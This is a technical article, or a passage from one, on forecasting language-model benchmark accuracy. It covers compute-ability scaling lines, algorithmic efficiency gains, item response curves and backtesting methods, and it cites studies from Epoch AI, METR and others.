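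Adding post-training to the FLOP count doesn't correct the ability line. The worked example uses an invented slope of 1.2 per tenfold increase in compute. If post-training uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, tripling it raises total compute by 2% and predicted ability by 0.01. If that tripling improves the model as much as tripling pre-training would, the true gain is 0.57. If the whole reasoning recipe improves the model as much as ten times the pre-training would, the model trained with 10²³ FLOP has an ability of 1.2 instead of 0, and its expected accuracy is 60.9% instead of 38.4%.

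This imbalance can't last, because post-training won't keep using so little compute. Epoch AI cites one estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and tripling it would then double total training compute. Epoch therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI's next generation would return to larger training runs. If so, the mismatch between compute and ability is worst while developers are scaling up a new technique that still uses little compute, and a line fitted before that period needs a new intercept after it.

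Two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, show the effect with pre-training held fixed. DeepSeek made R1, a reasoning model, by further training the base model behind V3. Epoch AI puts V3 at 133.1 on the index (90% interval 128.6–135.6) and R1 at 139.7 (137.3–140.8). This comparison can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers, because R1 has both.

Training compute figures leave out the compute a model uses to generate longer answers. In Ruan and colleagues' fitted curves, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy sharply without extra training. An ability estimate therefore applies to a model at a particular reasoning setting. Ho and colleagues, for example, list Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a reasoning budget of 64,000 tokens, and they keep the best score when a model has scores under several settings. If a forecaster fits a line to models that answer directly and applies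 it to one that reasons at length, the test conditions change along with the training compute.

It's also unclear what should count as training compute. A developer can use a large model to write training text for a small one, and the small model's FLOP count leaves out the large model's training. Ho and colleagues removed models distilled from larger ones, but developers often don't disclose distillation. Ho and colleagues think even o3 may have been partly distilled from GPT-4.5. Epoch's figure for GPT-5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5.

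Often no training compute figure is available. In the discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an Epoch staff member described compute data as much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Forecasters therefore estimate slopes on open families such as Llama and apply them to closed models that have a different recipe and a guessed C. Base model quality is one substitute for compute. According to thezvi's newsletter *AI #197*, OpenAI has shared the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is the exponential of the pre-training loss, so it would measure pre-training quality without a FLOP count, but not what post-training added.

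### How fast efficiency improves

Better algorithms and better data raise the intercept α over time. Ho and colleagues estimate the yearly rate in three steps:

1. Fit θ = α + β·log10 C within families that share a recipe, and average the slopes. (They use natural logarithms, so their coefficient of 0.168 is a β of 0.39.)
2. With β fixed, calculate each model's intercept as α = θ − β·log10 C.
3. Measure how much α rises per year among leading models, and convert it into compute as 10^(Δα/β).

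Among leading models, α rose by about 0.30 a year. Dividing by the slope of 0.39 gives 0.77, and 10^0.77 is about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about sixfold each year. The uncertainty ranges from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, mainly because the slope is uncertain. Llama 1 and Llama 2 have slopes of 0.41 and 0.46, which imply yearly gains of fivefold and fourfold. Llama 3.1 has a slope of 0.28, which implies a twentyfold gain. A smaller slope means that extra compute raises ability less, so better recipes have to explain more of the progress. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 slope but found no good reason to exclude it.

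Their other methods give different answers:

| Method | Yearly efficiency gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from Llama families, models that lead in ability | 6× | 1–50× |
| Slope from Llama families, models that lead in efficiency | 9× | 3–40× |
| Slope from all models with known compute, models that lead in ability | 2.7× | 1.1–6.5× |
| Slope from all models with known compute, models that lead in efficiency | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
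| One regression on compute and release date | 20× | 7–40× |
| Direct comparison of models with similar ability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |

The last method is very sensitive to single pairs of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar ability and around a fifth of the training compute. Annualizing that difference would give an implausible 5¹²-fold (about 244 million-fold) yearly reduction in the compute needed for a given ability.

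With the invented slope of 1.2, a threefold yearly gain adds 1.2 × log10 3 = 0.57 to ability and a sixfold gain adds 1.2 × log10 6 = 0.93. In the worked example, the forecast for a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP was 60.9%. If the developer trains the model a year later with the same compute, the forecast becomes 72.3% with a threefold gain and 78.3% with a sixfold one. Over the full range of yearly gains, from 1 to 50 times, the forecast goes from 60.9% to 89.7%. One year of unknown progress in recipes is a larger source of error than the mistaken slope of 0.9, which put the forecast off by 12 points at that compute.

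GPT-4.5 came almost two years after GPT-4 and used ten times the pre-training compute. Ho and colleagues' central estimates imply that its ability should have been 0.97 higher, with 0.39 from compute and 0.58 from better recipes, but the measured gain was 0.49. The likely reason is that many of the leading models behind the sixfold yearly rate for recipes are reasoning models, so the rate includes gains from post-training, and GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model. Applying that rate to pre-training recipes alone would therefore overstate their contribution, and adding a separate allowance for reasoning would count the same gains twice.

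### Why date and compute are hard to separate

The obvious way to include better recipes is to add the date t, in years, to the ability line:

θ = α + β·log10 C + γ·t

The training compute of leading models has grown fairly steadily with time. If it grows g orders of magnitude a year, ability rises by βg + γ a year, so we can estimate only that sum from the history of leading models, not β and γ separately.

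Suppose compute grows fivefold a year, Epoch's figure for the largest training runs, so g = 0.70. A slope of 1.2 with a threefold yearly efficiency gain raises ability by 0.84 + 0.57 = 1.41 a year. A slope of 0.6 with a 45-fold yearly gain raises it by 0.42 + 0.99, also 1.41. Both fit the past equally well and make the same forecast as long as compute keeps growing fivefold a year. If compute stops growing, the first predicts a gain of 0.57 a year and the second 0.99. Compute and date are not perfectly collinear in real data, but the table's regression on both, which gave 20×, depends on small departures from steady growth.

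Estimating β within one family avoids the problem, since the models share a recipe and a release date. But each family has only a few data points, mostly from models much smaller than the leading ones. This approach also assumes that new recipes raise the line relating ability to compute without changing its slope, β. Ho and colleagues point out that if a new recipe changes β, the efficiency gain depends on the scale of the training run, and they did not have enough data to check. Estimating β from all models together attributes some of the effect of better recipes to compute, because newer models tend to have more of both. As a result, the efficiency gains in the table's third and fourth rows are underestimated.

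### Forecasting ability by date

When compute is unknown, a forecaster can extrapolate ability over calendar time and use the benchmark curves as before. The most recent trend is from Epoch AI, using data from 1 September 2026. The highest score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the leading non-reasoning models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The trend reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a new leading model on that date.

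The second link turns ability into accuracy. Epoch's methodology page lists a difficulty of 145.4 for both WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and the visual puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI. WeirdML has a discrimination of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has 0.21. At an index value of 170, the curves give about 88% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI. The prediction interval for ability corresponds to 84–92% on WeirdML, not counting noise in the benchmark or error in its curve.

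Forecasts that extend a trend over time become inaccurate when the causes of the trend change. If the non-reasoning trend had continued, no model would have reached GPT-5's level until about the middle of 2027. When Ho and colleagues forecast from the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, they somewhat underestimated progress over the following year. Their test for a change of pace dates the change to April 2024, with ability growing 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That is some months before the first reasoning models, and the test is unreliable. On simulated data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the change to April 2024, when growth rose from about 8 points a year to about 15.

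METR's related time horizon model bases a task's difficulty on how long a skilled human needs to complete it instead of on models' scores, and METR extrapolates the trend in ability over calendar time. Ho and colleagues' ability estimates closely track the logarithm of the horizon (R² of 0.85), and their trend of 0.55 a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. Human times are easier to interpret than an ability score like 2.65, but the tasks must be long enough to challenge the strongest systems. METR said in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By then, it had estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

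In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) compared models of different sizes within Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They found that the logarithm of the horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, over about four orders of magnitude. However, they inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores, and they say their own direct tests of the Llama models were less careful than the usual ones at METR, where Becker works.

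The line also levels off at the top, and so does the index. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so compute grows in proportion to parameters. The index rises by 10.8 points per tenfold increase in compute from 8 to 70 billion parameters, but by only 4.6 from 70 to 405 billion, although the uncertainty intervals are wide. Whitfill and colleagues suspect that the largest models had too little training text for their size. When they replaced actual compute with the least compute that would reach the same pre-training loss, the share of variation explained rose to 95%.

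Their forecast also assumes that developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute limits how many they can run. The horizon then grows in proportion to total research compute, and if compute's growth rate halves, so does the horizon's. This would explain how GPT-5 could improve on GPT-4.5 with a smaller final run, since OpenAI's total research compute went up. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues expect systems with an even chance of completing one-month tasks in 2033, whereas extrapolating the trend over time gives 2029. The forecast would be too late if research labor, human or automated, matters more than they assume, and they do not regard results from two model families as decisive.

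## When ability does not predict accuracy, and how to check a forecast

Even if a forecaster predicts the target model's ability exactly, the accuracy forecast can be wrong, because the item curves may not describe that model's answers. A backtest measures the combined error of predicting ability from compute and accuracy from ability. The forecaster holds out the strongest existing models, fits everything to the weaker ones, and then predicts the held-out models' scores.

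### Benchmark averages and single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) backtests forecasts on MMLU and BIG-Bench with 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, covering five orders of magnitude of compute. The method treats each benchmark or task as a whole. It predicts a model's loss from its size and amount of training data, then converts the loss to a score with an S-curve fitted to the weaker models.

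When the researchers extrapolated benchmark averages over a tenfold increase in compute, the forecasts were off by 6 points on average, and the error grew the further they extrapolated. Single BIG-Bench tasks were harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but much larger for some, particularly tasks scored by multiple choice. These forecasts still beat chance and a baseline that used each task's average.

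An average score is easier to forecast than the individual scores in it because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the forecasts for 25 tasks are each typically off by 15 points. The forecast of their average is then off by about 3 points if the errors are unrelated, and by about 7 if they correlate at 0.2. The same arithmetic applies to the items in a benchmark, so an accurate forecast of the benchmark average is weak evidence that the individual item curves are right. A forecaster who needs the score on one subject or one type of question should backtest that part separately.

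Epoch AI also found that steep rises in benchmark scores are hard to predict from low-scoring models alone. The same problem occurs with individual items that no model solves. For a whole benchmark it is easy to spot, because all the models used in the fit score close to chance.

### Tasks that do not improve smoothly

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results that Gadre and colleagues had published for 46 tasks. They plotted each task's score against validation loss, the pre-training loss on held-out text, and sorted the plots into six types. On 18 tasks (39%), the score improved along a straight line after they transformed the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse as loss improved, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed low and then climbed steeply.

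The 39% figure is too pessimistic for item response forecasts in one respect. Lourie and colleagues count steep climbs as irregular because an S-curve is hard to extrapolate, but the item model produces S-curves. Tasks where scores fall or change direction are a more serious problem, because under the item model the chance of success never falls as ability rises. The counts are also approximate, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the shape of their plots and give no numerical cutoff.

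A forecaster can look for such tasks by splitting the benchmark into groups of similar items and plotting each group's accuracy against the ability of the calibration models. If a group's accuracy declines for the strongest models, its curves are not safe to extrapolate to more capable ones.

### Changes in how the test is run

Lourie and colleagues also compared Gadre's results with DataDecide's on the ten tasks that both projects had used. The projects had some training data in common, including C4, a large collection of web text. But they differed in model design, prompts, the number of worked examples in the prompt and, on CommonsenseQA, the number of answer options. To put the models on one axis, Lourie and colleagues measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on C4. The trends differed on three tasks:

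| Task | Gadre and colleagues | DataDecide |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Rising | Rising, but with a different shape and amount of noise |
| CommonsenseQA | Changes direction | Smooth improvement |
| BoolQ | Visible trend | No trend |

The BoolQ result suggests another explanation for one of the item response method's failures on DataDecide. Truong and colleagues blamed the similarity of BoolQ's questions, whereas Lourie and colleagues say that the DataDecide models cover too narrow a range of loss for a trend to show. Both could be true, but the first problem would require a better benchmark and the second would require stronger models.

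The CommonsenseQA result shows that a question's difficulty depends on its prompt and answer options. Removing one wrong option from a five-option question raises the guessing floor from 0.20 to 0.25, and the removed option may be the one that misled weaker models. The forecaster should therefore keep the prompt, options and scoring the same from calibration to forecast. If any of them has to change, rerunning a few calibration models will show whether the old item parameters still predict their answers.

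The text used to measure loss matters too. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large text collection, followed the same curve when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on code in 100 programming languages, C4 looked like the better training data. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, measuring loss on code instead of C4 reversed which training data looked better.

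An item response forecast doesn't need loss, but a forecaster who substitutes loss or perplexity for an unknown compute figure faces this problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss tracks capability across changes in scale, architecture and even the tokenizer, as long as the pre-training data stay the same. Loss is therefore a safer predictor within a model family than between families.

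### Why accuracy is harder to predict than probability

A mark on a multiple-choice question depends on the wrong options as well as the right one. In this invented example, the probability of the correct answer triples with each tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute (FLOP) | Correct option | Strongest wrong option | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10²² | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0 |
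| 10²³ | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1 |

The mark goes from right to wrong and back again because the wrong option's probability also rises, at a less regular rate.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters in five model families on 12 benchmarks. They started with the log-probability of the correct answer's text, converted it to a probability, divided that by the total probability of all the answer options, and converted the result to a right-or-wrong mark. At each stage, they calculated the correlation between a question's score and training compute across the models in a family.

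On ARC Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability. Only 40% did when the score was the probability divided by the total for all options, and the share fell further when the score was a right-or-wrong mark. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the option probabilities, did no better than the normalized probabilities because it also depends on the wrong options.

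Part of the final drop occurs because a mark has only two values. Even a question whose mark changes just once, from wrong to right, as compute grows has a rank correlation of at most 0.87. If the change comes among the smallest or largest quarter of the models, the correlation is below 0.75. This limit cannot explain the earlier drop from 90% to 40%, because the scores before and after that drop are continuous.

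Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts in probability between wrong options don't average out over a benchmark, since a shift affects accuracy only if it changes which option is most probable. But Epoch AI's backtests suggest that some of the unpredictability averages out, because benchmark averages were easier to forecast than single tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options usually rise together as compute grows, which might let a forecaster fit a trend to every wrong option of every question. They didn't test this, and the spread is discouraging, since models that give the right answer the same probability can give wrong answers probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude.

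A forecaster can use the calibration models to check how well a Beta-IRT forecast of probability predicts accuracy. If models with the same average probability differ in accuracy by 5 points, even a perfect forecast of the probability leaves accuracy uncertain by about 5 points.

### Items that do not follow their curves

**Stronger models can do worse on an item.** For example, mid-sized models may do worse than small ones because they have learned a common misconception. Suppose small models solve an item 25% of the time, mid-sized ones 10% and large ones 90%. A fit to the small and mid-sized models gives the item a negative discrimination and forecasts a success rate near zero for the large models. If the fit allows only positive discriminations, as in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, the curve is nearly flat at about 17%. If a tenth of the benchmark's items behave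 this way, the flat curves make the accuracy forecast about 7 percentage points too low.

A discrimination at or below zero is a sign that higher ability does not bring higher accuracy on a question. The MMLU questions with zero discrimination in Takayama and Shimizu's calibration could include such questions. Average discrimination was lowest in college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics.

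When an item's discrimination d is near zero, its difficulty (z = −h/d, where h is the intercept) also becomes meaningless. With h = −0.5, z is 5 when d = 0.1 and 50 when d = 0.01, yet the predicted probabilities of a correct answer differ by less than 7 percentage points at any ability between −3 and 3. Takayama and Shimizu warn that one such item can dominate the average difficulty of a whole subject. A forecaster should calculate probabilities directly from h and d and be wary of comparing average difficulties.

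**Equally able models can be good at different items.** If discriminations are positive, the two-parameter curve gives the more able model a better chance on every item. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) removes this constraint by placing every model and item at a point in a shared space. The chance of success then depends on the distance between the two points, as well as on the overall effects of the model and the item. This could describe existing models better, but an untrained model has no position yet, so the forecaster would have to assume that it will lie near the smaller models in its family.

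**An answer key can be wrong.** LLM Foundry, the evaluation software that Gadre and colleagues used, had incorrect answers for SocialIQA until a later version fixed them, so Lourie and colleagues left the task out of their analysis. Weak models fail a question with a wrong key just as they fail a hard one, so a forecaster who calibrates on weak models will expect stronger models to solve it eventually. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and the target model answers 98% of the other questions correctly, it will score about 93%. Agreement among the strongest models on an option that the key marks as wrong can reveal a wrong key, but a shared misconception can cause the same agreement, so someone has to read the question.

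**Models may have seen the answers.** A model can answer a question correctly regardless of ability if the question and its answer were in its training data. Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high guessing floors as a sign of such contamination, and low ceilings as a sign of badly written questions. With only 12 models, neither sign is strong evidence. A low ceiling is hard to distinguish from high difficulty, and across their 11 benchmarks, the harder ones had lower average ceilings (rank correlation −0.95). The three benchmarks with the highest guessing floors (ARC Challenge, HellaSwag and MMLU) were also the three easiest, and all three are multiple choice.

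A better test for contamination is to write new questions of the same type. If a model family does better than its curves predict on the public questions but not on the new ones, contamination is the likely reason. Schaeffer and colleagues found that INCITE, one of their five families, was a slight outlier and speculated that its training data contained benchmark questions.

### Item parameters in other languages

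Translating a benchmark is a severe test of whether its item parameters stay the same when the wording changes. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, researchers at the University of Copenhagen tested 102 models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models were tuned to follow instructions and had fewer than 20 billion parameters. The researchers fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter curves separately in each language and, for MMLU, in each of six subject areas.

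The table gives the average rank correlation of the three-parameter estimates between pairs of languages. The last column is a noise check that compares estimates from two random halves of the models within one language.

| Parameter | Between languages, MGSM | Between languages, MMLU | Between halves of the models, MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.47 | 0.51 | not reported |
| Guessing floor | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
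| Discrimination | 0.10 | about 0.10 | 0.62 |

Discriminations hardly transfer. Those estimated from each half of the models agree fairly well, so noise is not the main reason. Difficulty transfers best, and the researchers call it reliable, but with a correlation of about 0.5, the order of many items still changes a lot.

They also tested individual items for a shift in difficulty relative to English, using the most stable quarter of the items to put the two languages on a common scale. On MGSM, 48.3% of the tested items shifted significantly, ranging from 34% to 63% across languages. On MMLU, 31.8% did, ranging from 21% to 69%, with the highest share in Swahili. The test left out the most stable quarter, so if none of those items shifted, the MGSM figure corresponds to about 36% of all 250 items. The average shift was 1.14 units on MGSM and 1.50 on MMLU.

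Changes in item difficulty can lower a model's accuracy even when the average difficulty stays the same. A model whose ability is 2 units above the difficulty of every item has an 88.1% chance of answering each one correctly. If half of the items become 1.14 units harder and the other half 1.14 units easier, the average chance falls to 83.1%. With a shift of 2.67 units, the average for Swahili on MMLU, it falls to 66%. Reusing the English parameters would therefore overestimate a strong model's accuracy even if the translated test had the same average difficulty.

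The study found that the order of difficulties was more consistent between languages in science and medicine than in the other subjects, and the researchers conclude that science questions are more stable. But their test of individual items found the most shifts in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (45.1%) and the fewest in the humanities (23.5%). These results could both hold if difficulties are further apart in the science subjects, because an item could then shift a long way without changing places with many others. For a forecast of accuracy, the size of the shifts matters more than the order.

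Curves that fitted the answers better did not select items that ranked new models more accurately. The two-parameter curve fitted better than the one-parameter curve in all 53 combinations of language and subject, and the three-parameter curve fitted better still in 43 of them. For each curve, the researchers selected the half of the items with the most information and checked whether accuracy on that half ranked new models in the same order as the full test. On MMLU, the median rank correlation was 1.00 with the one-parameter curve, 0.83 with the two-parameter curve and 0.69 with the three-parameter curve, compared with about 0.70 for random halves. Under the three-parameter curve, new models also scored about 18 points higher on the selected half than on the full test, so raw accuracy on informative items is a poor forecast of the benchmark score.

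### Checking a forecast

Most of these problems will show up in a careful backtest. The procedure has six steps:

1. Hide the models with the most training compute and forecast their accuracy.
2. Calibrate the items only on models weaker than the hidden ones.
3. Compare the errors with those of two simple forecasts, a sigmoid curve fitted to the benchmark's average score against log compute and a forecast of no change from the strongest fitted model.
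4. Test how well each item's curve fits the answers.
5. Count how often the hidden models' scores fall within the forecast intervals.
6. State how far the final forecast reaches beyond the data.

Hiding models at random would mostly test interpolation. In the worked example, a slight bend in the ability line lowered the forecast at 10²⁵ FLOP by more than 13 points. With that bend, hiding the middle model and drawing a line through the other two gives an ability error of only 0.10, and hiding the largest model gives 0.20. The error at 10²⁵ FLOP, two orders of magnitude beyond the data, is 0.83. If there are enough models, the hidden ones should therefore be about as far beyond the fitted ones in training compute as the target is beyond all of them.

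The second step prevents the calibration from using answers that will not exist for a real target. Items that no fitted model solves should stay in the benchmark, and the forecast should include a range for their contribution.

Comparing a method's error with those of the simple forecasts shows whether it is small for that benchmark. On HellaSwag, a no-change forecast from Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 70B would have been off by 9.6 points. A method with an error of 6 points, the average in Epoch AI's backtests, would reduce that error by only a little more than a third. On GSM8K, where scores rose much more over the same range, an error of 6 points would be excellent. If a sigmoid fitted to the average score does as well as the item curves, the item parameters have not improved the forecast, though they may still reduce the number of questions each model has to answer.

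For item fit, the forecaster groups models of similar ability and compares the number that solved an item with the number its curve predicts:

r = (observed − Σ P_i) / √(Σ P_i(1 − P_i))

The sums are over the models in the group. If ten models each have a 74% chance on an item and only three solve it, r = (3 − 7.4)/1.39, or about −3.2. Such a value would be rare if the curve were right, but with 5,000 items about 14 would fall above 3 or below −3 by chance. The strongest group matters most, because the forecast extends the curves from there. The error in that group's forecast accuracy is the observed minus the predicted proportion correct, averaged over all items.

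The forecaster should also check pairs of items for local independence. If two items' residuals correlate across models of the same ability, their errors will not cancel when item scores are averaged.

Fitting the model with a second method is another useful check because it can reveal problems that are not visible from one fit. When the Copenhagen researchers fitted the two-parameter curve by variational inference and by maximizing the posterior probability, the two sets of discriminations had an average rank correlation of only 0.13. They rejected the variational estimates because that method had pushed the discriminations towards zero.

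Interval coverage is the share of hidden scores that fall inside their forecast intervals. If 90% intervals are accurate, about 18 of 20 independent forecasts should contain the hidden score, and there is only a 4% chance that 15 or fewer will. But forecasts of one hidden model's scores on 20 benchmarks are not independent, because an error in its estimated ability shifts them all. The count should therefore include several hidden models from different families. Intervals that leave out a source of uncertainty can be much too narrow, as in the simulations by Kuha and Bakk.

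A forecast's distance beyond the data has two parts. The first is the ratio of the target model's compute to that of the largest fitted model. The second is the share of the forecast gain that comes from items no fitted model had a reasonable chance of solving. In the worked forecast, this share was 68% for the last tenfold step in compute.

### Which checks the published studies made

The table compares six studies on the first three steps.

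| Study | What the researchers hid | Calibrated only on weaker models? | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Larger models of each new data mixture | Apparently not, since the calibration mixtures included 1-billion-parameter models | The route from compute to loss to accuracy |
| Epoch AI | Models with the most scaled compute | Yes, but for whole tasks and benchmarks, not items | Chance and a per-task average |
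| Ruan and colleagues | Models trained with more compute than Llama 2 7B | Yes, but for whole tasks, not items | A logistic curve in compute |
| Kearns | The 20% of models with the highest scores on one subtask | Yes, for the hidden subtask's curve | Principal components and parameter count |
| Zhou and colleagues | A random 20% of answers | No | Other ways of fitting item curves |
| *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* | A random 20% of models | No | Random sets of items |

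In Epoch AI's row, scaled compute is the compute needed to reach a model's predicted loss with the best balance of model size and training data. The last two studies split their data at random, which suits their questions because they did not aim to forecast stronger models. Their results are not evidence that item curves extrapolate to stronger models.

Truong and colleagues come closest to the full procedure, but their test does not cover the second step, and they report neither a no-change baseline nor a test of interval coverage. For item fit, they plot the fitted curve for one randomly chosen question per benchmark and report strong correlations between predicted and observed probabilities over all questions. These correlations can be high because questions differ in difficulty and models differ in ability, even if many of the curves have the wrong slope.

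The preregistered check by Ruan and colleagues is stricter than a backtest. Someone forecasting with an item response model could do the same by publishing the item parameters, the fitted line relating ability to training compute, and the target model's planned compute before the developer trains it.
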